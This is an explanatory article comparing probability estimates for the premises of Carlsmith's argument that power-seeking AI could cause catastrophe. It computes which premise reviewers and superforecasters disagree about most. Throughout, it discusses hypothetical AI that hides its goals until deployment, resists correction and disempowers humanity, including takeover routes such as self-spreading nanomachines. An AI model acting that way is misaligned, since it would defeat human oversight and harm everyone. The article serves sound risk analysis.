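# Which premise carries the most disagreement in structured estimates of AI catastrophe risk

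## What are the premises, and how is disagreement about one of them measured?

Existential risk from artificial intelligence is the possibility that advanced AI will kill everyone or permanently leave humanity without control over its future. People who have studied the arguments closely put the probability anywhere from about 0.1% to 20% or more.

People can give the same estimate of the overall risk and still disagree about almost everything behind it. Suppose three people all answer "1%". One may think dangerous AI is a century away. Another may expect it within a decade but trust engineers to control it. The third may expect it to escape control but doubt that it could overpower eight billion people.

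Several researchers and organisations have split the argument for AI catastrophe into premises. Each premise is one step in the argument, and people estimate its probability assuming the earlier steps hold. Comparing these estimates should show which premise people disagree about most. A common claim is that it is misalignment, meaning whether engineers can build powerful AI that does not pursue power against their wishes. The three other serious candidates are when powerful AI will arrive, whether people will deploy it in a dangerous state, and whether it could disempower humanity.

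Engineers split risks into steps long before AI researchers did. A review of risk modelling for advanced AI by Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) covers two classical techniques for doing this, among others. A fault tree starts from an accident and works backwards through the failures that could combine to produce it. An event tree starts from an initial failure and works forwards, with a probability at every fork. A chain of premises is roughly the path through an event tree on which everything goes wrong.

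Splitting an argument into premises can also make a dispute between opponents more productive. *A model-based approach to AI existential risk* (2023), which presents a computer model of the AI case, gives an example from the oil industry. Environmental groups, oil companies, fishermen and government agencies had fought for decades over what to do with old platforms off Santa Barbara. With a shared model, they focused on specific assumptions and options, 20 of the 22 organisations agreed on one plan, and the California legislature made it law. The example shows what people hope to gain from modelling the AI case, but the analogy is loose, because engineers know a great deal about oil platforms and nobody has yet observed an AI system trying to take over the world.

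### Carlsmith's six premises

Most of the premise-by-premise numbers trace back to *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith 2021), which set out a six-step argument that AI could cause an existential catastrophe by 2070 and put a probability on each step. Joe Carlsmith was then a researcher at Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation. He thought numbers communicated his best guesses better than phrases like "significant risk" and gave critics something definite to disagree with, though he asked readers to treat them as very tentative.

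The argument is about what Carlsmith calls APS systems. These have advanced capabilities (they beat the best humans at tasks that confer real power, such as scientific research, hacking or political strategy), agentic planning (they make and carry out plans to achieve objectives) and strategic awareness (they accurately model the effects of gaining or losing power over people). The premises, with his 2021 values, are as follows.

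1. Timelines, 65%. By 2070 it becomes possible and financially feasible to build APS systems.
2. Incentives, 80%. There are strong incentives to build them.
3. Misalignment, 40%. Building APS systems that do not seek power in unintended ways is much harder than building ones that do but still look attractive to deploy.
4. High-impact failure, 65%. Some deployed APS systems seek power in unintended ways and cause great damage, say over $1 trillion in total.
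5. Disempowerment, 40%. This power-seeking grows until roughly all of humanity is permanently disempowered.
6. Catastrophe, 95%. That loss of power is an existential catastrophe, by which Carlsmith means, loosely, an event that drastically reduces the value of the futures open to human civilisation.

He argued for some numbers at greater length than others. His 65% for timelines came from his own forecast of AI progress, which drew on other Open Philanthropy research and expert opinion, and he invited readers to substitute their own. He admitted that he had not thought very much about the last premise. The 20% he left for weak incentives covers worlds in which collections of specialised systems do the useful work, so there is little need for an AI that plans and understands power.

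The misalignment premise compares the difficulty of building a system that behaves well on the inputs it would really meet with the difficulty of building one that would misbehave but still looks good enough to release. Carlsmith did expect it to be very difficult to build a system that would never seek power on any input, but he found these two difficulties harder to judge. Training strongly against visible power-seeking might help a lot. A system might hide its intentions until release, but he regarded that as a fairly specific behaviour that developers would be watching for. On the other hand, a careless company might be tempted to release a very profitable system even without any deception. These considerations led him to give the premise a 40% probability.

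The next two premises concern what happens once such systems are in use. The trillion-dollar threshold is about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina, and Carlsmith expected smaller accidents to give warning before anything on that scale. He still put the probability as high as 65%, because many companies and governments, with very different levels of caution, would be deciding whether to deploy. He saw another large gap between a trillion dollars of damage and the end of human control. People might recall products, pass laws or agree on bans, and an AI system seeking more power would still need computers, money and some control over factories or people.

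Every number after the first is a conditional probability, the probability of one thing on the assumption that another is true. The usual notation for the probability of B given A is P(B | A), and the rule that connects it to the probability of both is

P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B | A).

Applying the rule five times gives the probability that all six premises hold:

0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 ≈ 0.051, or about 5%.

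Of 1,000 hypothetical futures, APS systems become feasible by 2070 in 650, and 520 of those also have strong incentives to build them. Alignment is much harder in 208 of the 520. High-impact failures follow in about 135 of those, humanity loses power in 54, and 51 end in existential catastrophe.

Carlsmith's 40% for misalignment assumes that the earlier premises hold, so it describes 208 futures out of 520, not out of 1,000. When he compressed the argument into three premises in an appendix, dropping the one about incentives, he lowered this probability to 35%. He reasoned that without strong incentives, a misaligned system would be less likely to look attractive to deploy. Because the estimate is conditional, someone who thinks APS systems will almost certainly not exist by 2070 still has to say what would happen if they did.

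Carlsmith treated the 5% as a lower bound because AI could seize power without every premise holding exactly as worded. He would have added perhaps a percentage point or two for such cases. By May 2022 he had raised the total to above 10%. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, Carlsmith (2025) gave a "double-digit" probability that AI destroys humanity's entire future, this time without a 2070 deadline. He gave no new values for the six premises with either revision, so it is unclear whether he had changed his mind about timelines, alignment or humanity's ability to fight back.

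### Who has given numbers

Open Philanthropy asked outside reviewers to assign their own probabilities to Carlsmith's premises. It later funded the forecasting company Good Judgment to give nearly the same survey to superforecasters, generalists with a proven record of accurate short-range forecasts. *Superforecasting the premises in “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* (Carlsmith 2023) describes this second survey. The forecasters first answered alone, then questioned one another on a shared platform, where others joined in, and gave their final answers in May 2023.

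The Forecasting Research Institute's Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament covered AI alongside nuclear war, pandemics and climate change. The institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports 169 participants, some superforecasters and the rest domain experts recruited for their knowledge of a particular risk. The four-stage process rewarded persuasive reasoning as well as accuracy. For a follow-up, the institute brought together 22 people who disagreed strongly about AI and had them look for cruxes, which are questions whose answers would change someone's estimate of the risk.

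| Exercise | Who answered | When | How many | A number for each premise? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carlsmith's report | Its author | 2021 | 1 | Yes |
| Reviews of the report | AI researchers, philosophers and others | Up to 2023 | 12 public reviews | Yes, with a few gaps |
| Good Judgment panel | Superforecasters | Final answers May 2023 | 21 reviewers, more in the final round | Yes, and for the outcome |
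| Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament | Superforecasters and domain experts | June–October 2022 | 169 | No: outcomes and separate questions |
| Follow-up on AI | Sceptical and concerned participants | April–May 2023 | 22 | No: the outcome and possible cruxes |
| Modeling Transformative AI Risk project | Nobody new: it reuses the reviewers' answers | 2023 | None | Yes |
| Surveys of AI researchers | Researchers in the field | Since 2016 | Varies | No full chain |

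The reviewers' row has gaps because some reviewers were reluctant to break the risk up the way Carlsmith does. Some critics object to multiplying premises at all, and their objection is as much about wording and structure as about AI.

Newer surveys don't necessarily cover these steps. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* discusses the fifth wave of the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, a recurring survey by the Forecasting Research Institute, published in February 2026. The dispute there is over when AI will beat superforecasters on a forecasting benchmark, which bears on how fast capabilities grow but hardly at all on whether a misaligned system could disempower anyone. The answers to Carlsmith's six questions all date from 2023 or earlier, so they predate most of today's AI systems.

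### Three measures that can disagree

Suppose ten people each give a probability for every premise. There are at least three reasonable ways to measure which premise they disagree about most, and these can give different answers.

The simplest measure of disagreement about a premise is the ratio spread, which is the highest estimate divided by the lowest. It suits a chain of multiplied probabilities because doubling the probability of any one premise doubles the final result. If two people estimate a premise at 1% and 10% but agree on everything else, the ratio spread is 10 and their final results also differ tenfold. If they instead estimate it at 90% and 99%, the ratio spread is only 1.1 and their final results barely differ.

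In another sense, though, those two pairs are equally far apart. The person who says 99% leaves one chance in a hundred that the premise fails, and the person who says 90% leaves ten. That is the same tenfold disagreement, now about failure. Log-odds treat the two cases alike. The odds of a probability p are p/(1−p), so 90% means odds of 9 to 1, and the log-odds are the natural logarithm of that figure:

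log-odds(p) = ln(p / (1−p)).

On this scale, 1% is −4.6, 10% is −2.2, 50% is 0, 90% is 2.2 and 99% is 4.6. The gap between 1% and 10% is 2.4, the same as the gap between 90% and 99%. This is a good way to measure disagreement because, under Bayes' rule, a given piece of evidence moves a person's log-odds by the same amount wherever that person starts. Moving someone by 2.4, whether from 1% to 10% or from 90% to 99%, takes evidence that is eleven times as likely if the premise is true as if it is false.

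*A model-based approach to AI existential risk* measures disagreement in log-odds. It converts the reviewers' answers on each premise to log-odds and fits a bell curve with the same variance. It also notes that experts in this field differ unusually widely. One may say 15% where another says 80%, a gap that would be rare between two weather forecasters predicting rain. Those two estimates have a ratio spread of 5.3 and a log-odds gap of 3.1, which makes them closer together than the 1% and 10% estimates by ratio but further apart by log-odds.

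The ratio is biased towards premises with low probabilities. If everybody puts a premise at 80% or more, its ratio spread cannot exceed 1.25. A more pessimistic reader who raised Carlsmith's 95% for the catastrophe premise to 100% would increase the total by only about a twentieth, while a more optimistic reader could lower it by much more.

Both measures, when taken between the highest and lowest answers, also depend on only two people. If the most sceptical member of a panel changes an answer from 0.5% to 0.01%, the ratio spread grows fiftyfold even if nobody else changes theirs. An answer of exactly zero makes both measures unusable, because the ratio would require dividing by zero and the log-odds would be minus infinity. Using the variance of everyone's log-odds, as the model does, reduces the influence of extreme answers but does not eliminate it.

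Neither measure shows which premise makes people's final estimates differ. For that one needs the variance share, the part of the variation in people's final (logged) estimates that comes from one premise. Let p_i be a person's probability for premise i, and let P be the product of all that person's premises. Logarithms turn the product into a sum, ln P = ln p_1 + ln p_2 + …, and the variance of a sum splits exactly into one piece for each term. The share of premise i is

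Cov(ln p_i, ln P) / Var(ln P).

Cov is the covariance, which is positive when people who are above average on the premise also tend to be above average on the total. Var is the variance of the logged totals. The shares for all the premises add up to 100%.

Take two premises, A and B, and three invented people.

| | Premise A | Premise B | Product P |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 20% | 95% | 19% |
| Ben | 10% | 90% | 9% |
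| Cora | 5% | 50% | 2.5% |

Premise A is more divisive by ratio spread (4, versus 1.9 for premise B), but premise B is more divisive by log-odds gap (2.9, versus 1.6 for premise A).

For the variance share, take the natural logarithm of every entry and subtract the average of its column:

- for premise A, Ana is at +0.69, Ben at 0 and Cora at −0.69;
- for premise B, they are at +0.23, +0.18 and −0.41;
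- for the product, they are at +0.93, +0.18 and −1.10.

Multiplying each person's figure for a premise by the same person's figure for the product, then adding up the results, gives about 1.41 for premise A and 0.70 for premise B. Squaring each person's figure for the product and adding those up gives about 2.10. Premise A's share is therefore 1.41/2.10, or 67%, and premise B's is the other 33%. A covariance is an average and these are totals, but the shares are the same because the number of people cancels out in the division.

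If Ana and Cora swap their answers on premise B, so that Ana says 50% and Cora 95%, the column still contains the same three numbers, and its ratio spread and log-odds gap don't change. But the products become 10%, 9% and 4.75%. Ana now gives the highest probability for A and the lowest for B, so her two answers partly cancel. Premise A's share rises to 159%, and premise B's falls to −59%. The negative share means that disagreement about B brings the final estimates closer together. They differ by a factor of 2.1, but would differ by a factor of 4 if all three people agreed about B.

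The variance share is the best of the three measures for explaining why people's totals differ, because it includes everyone's answers and how they correlate across premises. Log-odds are better for judging how far apart two people are on a single premise. The variance share also requires the most data, since each person must have answered every premise. In practice, this limits it to the reviewers of Carlsmith's report and the Good Judgment panel. The tournament and its follow-up did not collect answers to every premise from anyone, so they can only provide other kinds of evidence.

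### Individuals, groups and private doubt

All of these measures compare individuals. News reports and summaries more often give the gap between group medians, which is a different quantity. In the follow-up to the tournament, the median sceptic ended at a 0.12% chance of existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 and the median concerned participant at 20%, a ratio of 167 and a log-odds gap of 5.3. But the organisers had recruited people to the two camps because they disagreed, so the size of the gap partly reflects that selection. The gap also doesn't measure how much people within each camp differed, or how widely opinion varies among experts at large.

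Multiplying a group's medians for each premise can also misstate its estimate that all of them are true, because the person in the middle on one premise need not be in the middle on the next. When Carlsmith multiplied the superforecasters' medians for his six premises, he got about 0.2%, while the group's own figure for all six being true was 1%. Working only from the six medians understates the group's estimate by a factor of about five. The panel's published individual forecasts come from the round in which people worked alone, but the May 2023 medians come from after they had argued with one another, so the spread of the individual forecasts does not measure disagreement around those medians.

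A single person can also be unsure of their own estimate. When Carlsmith set all his premises to low-end values and then to high-end values, his total ranged from about 1% to about 40%. Even his central estimate moved between roughly 1% and 10%, depending on his mood and which considerations he had in mind. This uncertainty is separate from disagreement between people, and a survey that takes one number from each respondent won't capture it.

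Grossi (2025), in *What are the odds?*, a commentary on another step-by-step account of AI risk, stresses a related distinction between risk and uncertainty. The same figure can express either. An estimate of 40% describes a risk when it comes from a well-understood process that turns out that way four times in ten. Someone who ‌says 40% for want of a better idea is uncertain, and may say 15% next month.

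*A model-based approach to AI existential risk* keeps two of these layers apart at first. An expert's probability expresses uncertainty about what will happen, and a second distribution describes how the experts' estimates vary. The model then lets users apply that second distribution to a single person's estimate to represent how unsure that person is. This is convenient, but it assumes that the spread among experts matches one person's uncertainty, which nobody has measured. The two could differ, since ten experts could each be very sure of a different answer, or all say 40% while guessing.

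Even a careful author like Carlsmith can change his total tenfold depending on his mood, without any new argument. A tenfold difference between two people's totals is therefore weak evidence of a settled disagreement, and a small difference in spread between two premises is even weaker evidence that people disagree more about one than the other.

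## Which premise divided the reviewers of the power-seeking report?

The reviewers of Carlsmith's report disagreed most about misalignment, if disagreement is measured by the ratio of the highest answer to the lowest. The highest probability anyone gave that premise was 800 times the lowest, but nearly all of that gap comes from one reviewer, the philosopher David Thorstad. Without his answers, the ratio is larger for both timelines and high-impact failure than for misalignment, and disempowerment explains just as much of the difference between reviewers' overall estimates as misalignment does.

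### Twelve sets of answers

Most of the reviewers read a draft of the report and filled in Open Philanthropy's *Alignment report reviewer questions*. Open Philanthropy asked for objections to each part of the argument and a rough probability for each premise. It warned that the claims were not precisely defined and that it only wanted a loose sense of how likely people found them. It suggested that anyone unsure what such a probability means think about bets. For example, someone who would rather win $10,000 if a ten-sided die comes up 1 than if an event happens considers that event less than 10% likely.

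Four of the named reviewers are philosophers: Ben Levinstein, Christian Tarsney, Thorstad and David Wallace. Ben Garfinkel, Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland, Neel Nanda and Nate Soares all work on AI risk in some way, while Leopold Aschenbrenner described himself as less steeped in the debate. Anonymous 1 is a software engineer on an AI research team, and Anonymous 2 is an academic computer scientist. Open Philanthropy chose whom to ask, so the group is not a random sample of experts.

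| Reviewer | Timelines | Incentives | Misalignment | High-impact failure | Disempowerment | Catastrophe | Overall risk by 2070 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aschenbrenner | 25% | 80% | 40% | 65% | 20% | 50% | 0.5% |
| Garfinkel | 30% | 80% | 15% | 50% | 30% | 75% | 0.4% |
| Kokotajlo | 77% | 90% | 75% | 90% | 95% | 98% | 65% |
| Levinstein | 75% | 65% | 65% | 80% | 50% | 90% | 12% |
| Lifland | 65% | 90% | 75% | 90% | 80% | 95% | 30% |
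| Nanda | 65% | 50% | 70% | 63% | 64% | 98% | 9% |
| Soares | 85% | None | 95%, given timelines only | 95% for the last three premises together | (joint answer) | (joint answer) | Over 77% |
| Tarsney | 55% | 80% | 50% | 40% | 50% | 80% | 3.5% |
| Thorstad | 75% | 20% | 0.1% | 30% | 0.5% | 98% | 0.00002% |
| Wallace | 10% | 80% | 30% | 95% | 75% | None | 2% |
| Anonymous 1 | 90% | 50% | 80% | 10% | 90% | 70% | 2% |
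| Anonymous 2 | Over 99% (unclear) | 50% | None | Over 80% | Far below 1% | Far below 0.1% | Below 0.001% |
| *Carlsmith* | *65%* | *80%* | *40%* | *65%* | *40%* | *95%* | *5%* |

Soares's row looks different because he answered the three-premise version of the argument. In *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, he gave 85% for timelines, 95% for misalignment and 95% for everything after that, which multiply to 77%. He thought these numbers were a bit low.

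Reviewers did not have to get their overall figure by multiplying. Kokotajlo's six answers multiply to 44%, but he put the risk at 65%.

The table may understate how much the reviewers disagreed, because they had seen Carlsmith's own numbers. Aschenbrenner (2021), in *Alignment report reviewer questions*, openly adopted his 80% for incentives, 40% for misalignment and 65% for high-impact failure. Garfinkel, Tarsney and Wallace also gave exactly 80% for incentives, and Lifland and Nanda gave exactly 65% for timelines. Nobody repeated Carlsmith's 40% for disempowerment. Some of the matches may be coincidence, since people like round numbers, but the reviewers may still have disagreed about incentives more than their answers show.

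### How far apart the answers are

The spreads, variance shares and substitutions below are original calculations from these answers, not figures from Open Philanthropy or the reviewers. They count "over 99%" as 99%, and they exclude Anonymous 2's answers on disempowerment and catastrophe and all of Soares's answers except on timelines.

| Premise | Lowest to highest | Ratio spread | Log-odds gap | Ratio spread without Thorstad | Log-odds gap without Thorstad |
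|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Timelines | 10% to over 99% | 9.9 | 6.8 | 9.9 | 6.8 |
| Incentives | 20% to 90% | 4.5 | 3.6 | 1.8 | 2.2 |
| Misalignment | 0.1% to 80% | 800 | 8.3 | 5.3 | 3.1 |
| High-impact failure | 10% to 95% | 9.5 | 5.1 | 9.5 | 5.1 |
| Disempowerment | 0.5% to 95% | 190 | 8.2 | 4.8 | 4.3 |
| Catastrophe | 50% to 98% | 2.0 | 3.9 | 2.0 | 3.9 |

When all reviewers are included, misalignment has by far the widest spread as a ratio, but its spread in log-odds is almost the same as disempowerment's. The highest answer was 80% for misalignment and 95% for disempowerment. This difference barely affects the ratios but adds about 1.6 to disempowerment's log-odds gap.

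Thorstad gave the lowest answer for both misalignment and disempowerment. The next lowest were Garfinkel's 15% for misalignment and Aschenbrenner's 20% for disempowerment, so without Thorstad the ratio of highest to lowest answer falls to about 5 for each premise. The spreads for timelines and high-impact failure don't change, because other reviewers gave the extreme answers. Misalignment then has the fifth-largest spread of the six premises in log-odds, ahead of only incentives.

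The standard deviation of the log-odds gives similar results. With Thorstad included and Anonymous 2 left out, it is 2.5 for misalignment and 2.3 for disempowerment. Without Thorstad, misalignment falls to 1.1, while high-impact failure is 1.6 and timelines, disempowerment and catastrophe are all about 1.4.

If we again leave out Anonymous 2 and also drop the two highest and two lowest answers to each premise, the remaining answers range from 30% to 77% for timelines, 30% to 75% for misalignment, 40% to 90% for high-impact failure and 30% to 80% for disempowerment. All four ratio spreads lie between 2 and 3, so no premise divides the middle of the group much more than the others.

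A ranking of the premises that changes when one person out of twelve drops out is weak evidence about where experts in general disagree. This doesn't mean that Thorstad is wrong, and he has since defended his view at length.

Anonymous 2's answers could also change the ranking. If "far below 1%" for disempowerment meant 0.1%, that premise's ratio spread would be 950, higher than misalignment's. Their answer for catastrophe, far below 0.1%, would give a ratio spread of more than 980, the widest of all. Everyone else who answered put that premise at 50% or higher, so Anonymous 2 may have misread the question. Their timelines answer might mean "over 0.99%" instead of "over 99%", and reading it as about 1% would raise the ratio spread for timelines to 91.

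Soares's 95% for misalignment does not assume strong incentives, so it is not quite an answer to the same question. Including it would widen the log-odds gap for misalignment to 9.9, clearly ahead of disempowerment. Without Thorstad's estimate, the gap would be 4.7, in third place behind timelines and high-impact failure.

### Which premise explains the different totals

Nine reviewers gave a usable number for every premise, enough to calculate each premise's share of the variance. Each reviewer's total here is the product of their six answers, so Kokotajlo's counts as 44%.

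| Premise | Variance share, nine reviewers | Variance share without Thorstad |
|---|---|---|
| Timelines | 1% | 20% |
| Incentives | 9% | 2% |
| Misalignment | 48% | 25% |
| High-impact failure | 6% | 17% |
| Disempowerment | 36% | 25% |
| Catastrophe | 0% | 11% |

Thorstad's estimate is so far below the others that the variance across all nine mostly reflects his distance from everyone else. Without him, the variance of the logged totals falls by about 85%. The natural logarithms of his six answers add up to −15.3, of which −6.9 (45%) comes from misalignment and −5.3 (35%) from disempowerment. These percentages are close to the two premises' shares of the variance for all nine, which are 48% and 36%.

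The figure for timelines rises from 1% to 20% when Thorstad is excluded. He gave APS systems a 75% chance of becoming feasible by 2070, higher than most reviewers did, but he had the lowest total. With him included, reviewers who thought APS systems more likely did not reliably have higher totals. Among the other eight, answers on timelines track totals much more closely, because Aschenbrenner and Garfinkel had the lowest of both.

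Even the tie between misalignment and disempowerment depends on which reviewers are included. If one also leaves out Garfinkel, misalignment's share drops to 12%, below every premise except incentives, while disempowerment has 26% and high-impact failure 25%. If one leaves out Aschenbrenner instead, misalignment has the largest share, 29%, and disempowerment falls to 18%.

Wallace is missing from these calculations because he gave no number for catastrophe. His other five answers multiply to 1.7%, and he put the overall risk at 2%, so he probably thought disempowerment would almost certainly be a catastrophe. If he is added to the other eight reviewers on that assumption, timelines come first at 27%, just ahead of misalignment at 26% and disempowerment at 23%.

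Another way to compare the premises is to replace one of Carlsmith's six probabilities at a time with an extreme answer and keep his other five. His original probabilities multiply to 5.1%.

| Premise | Total with the lowest answer | Total with the highest answer |
|---|---|---|
| Timelines | 0.8% (Wallace) | 7.8% (Anonymous 2) |
| Incentives | 1.3% (Thorstad) | 5.8% (Kokotajlo, Lifland) |
| Misalignment | 0.013% (Thorstad) | 10.3% (Anonymous 1) |
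| High-impact failure | 0.8% (Anonymous 1) | 7.5% (Wallace) |
| Disempowerment | 0.064% (Thorstad) | 12.2% (Kokotajlo) |
| Catastrophe | 2.7% (Aschenbrenner) | 5.3% (Kokotajlo, Nanda, Thorstad) |

Doubting a single premise can be enough to dismiss the risk. Replacing Carlsmith's probability for misalignment with Thorstad's, while keeping Carlsmith's other probabilities, divides the total by 400. Raising any single probability doesn't take the total much above 12%, so reaching Kokotajlo's estimate requires being more pessimistic than Carlsmith at several steps.

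If Thorstad is excluded, the lowest answer on misalignment is Garfinkel's 15%, which alone would bring the total down to 1.9%. Aschenbrenner's 20% for disempowerment alone would bring it down to 2.6%. Wallace's answer on timelines and Anonymous 1's answer on high-impact failure would then lower the total the most, each to 0.8%.

### Would AI systems seek power at all?

Garfinkel and Thorstad gave the two lowest estimates for misalignment, and both doubted Carlsmith's claims about instrumental convergence. This is the idea that power is useful for almost any goal, so AI systems with many different goals will tend to seek it.

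Garfinkel agreed that, for the vast majority of possible goals, the best strategy would include harmful ways of gaining power. But he did not see why a system that had learned slightly wrong goals would usually seek power as a result. He imagined trainers who penalise anything close to violence and also penalise walking through a door marked "FIRE EXIT", the only such door in the training environment. In a new building, the system remains non-violent but sometimes walks through other fire exits, so it is misaligned without trying to gain power over anyone.

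He also described a toy car that can turn its engine on or leave it off. The car can't move with the engine off, so turning it on helps with almost every possible goal about where the car should go. But if trainers penalise the car every time it turns the engine on, it will soon learn to leave it off. Giving the car thousands more possible speeds would open up far more routes without making the training any harder. In this simple case, at least, the number of goals that power would serve doesn't affect how hard it is to train a system not to seek it.

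Garfinkel thought human evolution was a poor guide to whether AI systems would seek power, though it is a common argument for expecting them to. Violence often helped our ancestors to reproduce, whereas developers would almost never reward an AI system for it. He also found it hard to see how training could gradually turn a helpful assistant into a system that tries to take over, because it would first make clumsy, visible attempts that people would penalise. He was less confident about systems that plan, since they could work out such a strategy internally without trying it first.

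Carlsmith agreed that training against power-seeking might work and called this one of his main sources of optimism. But he worried that developers would reward good behaviour done for bad reasons. A system might pick up an ambitious goal early in training, realise that people would correct it if they noticed, and behave well until they could no longer stop it. It might also find ways around a specific ban, such as freezing people if its trainers had penalised killing. He said he would feel much better if he knew that systems would never hide their motives.

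Garfinkel thought it an open question whether building a useful AI that does not kill everyone is more like building planes or making trousers. Planes crash unless engineers work hard to prevent it, but no sensible way of making trousers results in trousers that explode. Carlsmith liked the comparison. He replied that many people worry because they think power-seeking comes naturally to any system that makes plans and understands its situation, and that things look much better if this is false.

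Garfinkel told Open Philanthropy that misalignment seemed to be the most important point of disagreement. His estimates do differ most from Carlsmith's on that premise, with timelines close behind. His total is about 13 times lower than Carlsmith's. His answer is 2.7 times lower on misalignment, 2.2 times lower on timelines, and about 1.3 times lower on each of high-impact failure, disempowerment and catastrophe.

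Thorstad wanted a more positive argument for instrumental convergence and doubted that AI could permanently disempower humanity. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad 2026) sets out his objection in detail. Even if power would help with many goals, it doesn't follow that many AI systems will pursue it. The argument for catastrophe needs an even stronger claim, that they will pursue power to the point of permanently disempowering humanity. Money would help Thorstad achieve many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the rule of law. An AI system could likewise find power useful but be unwilling to take it at humanity's expense.

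Thorstad accepts that training can produce the wrong goals. In one experiment, an agent that had learned to open chests with keys collected keys and ignored the chests when keys were plentiful. But he points out that such examples often come from very simple systems, and that language models understand human values far better. He asked OpenAI's GPT-4o to imagine being a superintelligent computer whose only aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible. When he asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up the research, it refused and gave sensible moral reasons. This is weak evidence against Carlsmith, who is partly concerned about systems that give reassuring answers in tests and behave differently later.

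Thorstad also criticises attempts to prove instrumental convergence mathematically. The best known, from 2021, is by Alexander Turner and colleagues, who consider an agent that moves between states of the world and receives a reward in each. If the rewards are reshuffled among the states in every possible way, then in most of these arrangements the agent does at least as well by moving to where it has more options. A system that has been shut down has only one option, to stay shut down, so in most arrangements the agent does at least as well by avoiding shutdown.

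Thorstad replies by replacing the shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states where the agent can move around counting sheep but can never leave. If Dreamland is large enough, the same theorem implies that most arrangements of rewards favour going there. Either AI systems really would choose to go there, which would give developers an easy way to make them safe, or counting arrangements of rewards is a poor guide to what AI systems will do. Garfinkel had made a similar point with his toy car.

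These are good reasons to doubt that anyone has shown that AI will seek power. But AI could still seek power even if every argument so far that it will is flawed. To arrive at a probability of 0.1%, one also has to think catastrophic power-seeking very unlikely to begin with. Garfinkel shared many of Thorstad's doubts but still gave misalignment a probability 150 times as high.

Carlsmith has since called instrumental convergence one of the weakest parts of his report and mentioned Garfinkel's review as an early example of the criticism. In *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking*, he argues that the classic case for AI risk relies heavily on the assumption that AI systems could take over very easily and in many different ways. If they couldn't, they would have to weigh the possible gains against the risk of failing. The misalignment premise therefore depends partly on the disempowerment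 premise, because someone who thinks humanity would be hard to overpower also has some reason to expect fewer AI systems to try.

### When it arrives, and whether people could recover

Wallace's 10% for timelines was well below anyone else's clear answer. He suspected that people would need to understand an AI system's goals and motivations to build an APS system at all, and he doubted that they would teach it goals through anything as crude as training data. If he is right, APS systems will take longer to arrive, but their developers will know much more about controlling them. That would fit his fairly low 30% for misalignment. If dangerous systems did go into use, however, he put the chance of high-impact failure at 95%, the highest answer to that premise.

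Aschenbrenner's 25% for timelines applies to APS systems, and he thought human-level AI considerably more likely. He expected long-range planning about power to be much harder to build than, say, a human-level language model. His disagreement with Carlsmith on timelines is therefore partly about the definition of an APS system. It also affected his view of the later premises, because he expected people to have plenty of experience with other capable AI by the time APS systems arrived, which could help them align the new systems and stop any that went wrong.

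Aschenbrenner put disempowerment at 20% because he expected people to be able to fight back. He thought competition and law would mostly keep AI in check, as they do countries and large companies whose goals conflict with everyone else's. People could use narrower AI systems to defend against hacking. They could also cut off a rogue system's supply of computer chips or bomb its data centres. Disempowerment would also require a deceptive system to seem harmless for years, and rival armies to all hand control to systems that failed in the same way. Aschenbrenner also considered society far too cautious about new technology, citing the slow approval of Covid vaccines.

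Carlsmith thought this too optimistic. Humans compete with one another and no single human rules the world, but chimpanzees have still lost control of their future to humans as a group. AI systems could likewise compete with one another while humanity lost control to them as a group. They would not have to conspire. If nobody knew how to align APS systems, everyone who built one would build a misaligned one. He also doubted that controlling chips would be enough, because running a system takes much less computing power than training it. He did agree that rivalry between AI systems was reassuring, at least until they became extremely powerful.

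Aschenbrenner's 50% for catastrophe, the lowest clear answer to that premise, follows from the same confidence that people can usually stop a dangerous AI. If they can, the ones they fail to stop will mostly be those that never seemed worth stopping. He imagined an AI that maximises economic output and slightly neglects opera. He also thought that an AI might turn out to have better values than humans. Carlsmith replied that people would usually want to stop the takeover but be unable to. He also expected an AI's goals to leave out most of what people care about, for instance if its goal were to maximise clicks on a website.

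Aschenbrenner may have counted some of his optimism twice. He said his 20% for disempowerment already mostly excluded the milder cases. If so, nearly all the remaining cases should be catastrophes, but he counted only half of them as such. He noted that his views did not fit the last few premises very well.

Anonymous 1 was also optimistic about people's ability to respond, but this showed in their answer on a different premise, high-impact failure. They gave it only 10%, while putting misalignment at 80% and disempowerment at 90%, both among the highest answers. They expected early warnings and feedback to prevent accidents on that scale. They also thought developers might need better control over how AI makes decisions before they could make it more capable. Aschenbrenner thought a trillion dollars of damage quite plausible but expected people to recover from it. Multiplying each reviewer's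 answers for high-impact failure and disempowerment gives similar results, 9% for Anonymous 1 and 13% for Aschenbrenner. Garfinkel found these two premises hard to judge separately, partly because he didn't know what kind of trillion-dollar disaster to imagine.

Kokotajlo saw many ways in which people might never get a suitable early warning, and he doubted that civilisation would respond well if they did. This led him to put the probability of disempowerment at 95%. Soares was similarly pessimistic about warnings. He expected a sufficiently intelligent AI to gain a decisive advantage over humanity, for example by designing nanomachines that spread unnoticed and then kill everyone at once. He thought the main obstacle to building such things was the quality of the thinking involved, so a system that thinks well enough could go from harmless to unstoppable very quickly. Carlsmith found such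 scenarios much harder to construct without nanotechnology, biotechnology or unlimited hacking. Soares also said he would give humanity much better odds if this kind of AI arrived after 2070, so for him timelines affect the later premises too.

Carlsmith's answers imply about a 10% chance that APS systems will disempower humanity if they are feasible and there are strong incentives to build them. Kokotajlo's imply 64%. In a discussion of the *draft report on existential risk from power seeking ai*, Carlsmith told a more pessimistic reader that he did not consider 10% obviously overconfident, though he took some objections of this kind seriously. Kokotajlo's answers are higher than Carlsmith's by a factor of 1.9 for misalignment, 1.4 for high-impact failure and 2.4 for disempowerment, so the two differ most on whether people could still regain control after a trillion-dollar disaster.

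## Where did superforecasters part from the report's author?

The Good Judgment superforecasters thought misalignment more likely than Carlsmith did, but their main disagreement with him was over what would happen next. Their median probability for disempowerment was 5%, compared with his 40%, which is the widest gap by ratio. In log-odds, the widest gap is on the last premise, that humanity's loss of power would be an existential catastrophe.

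### From first answers to final medians

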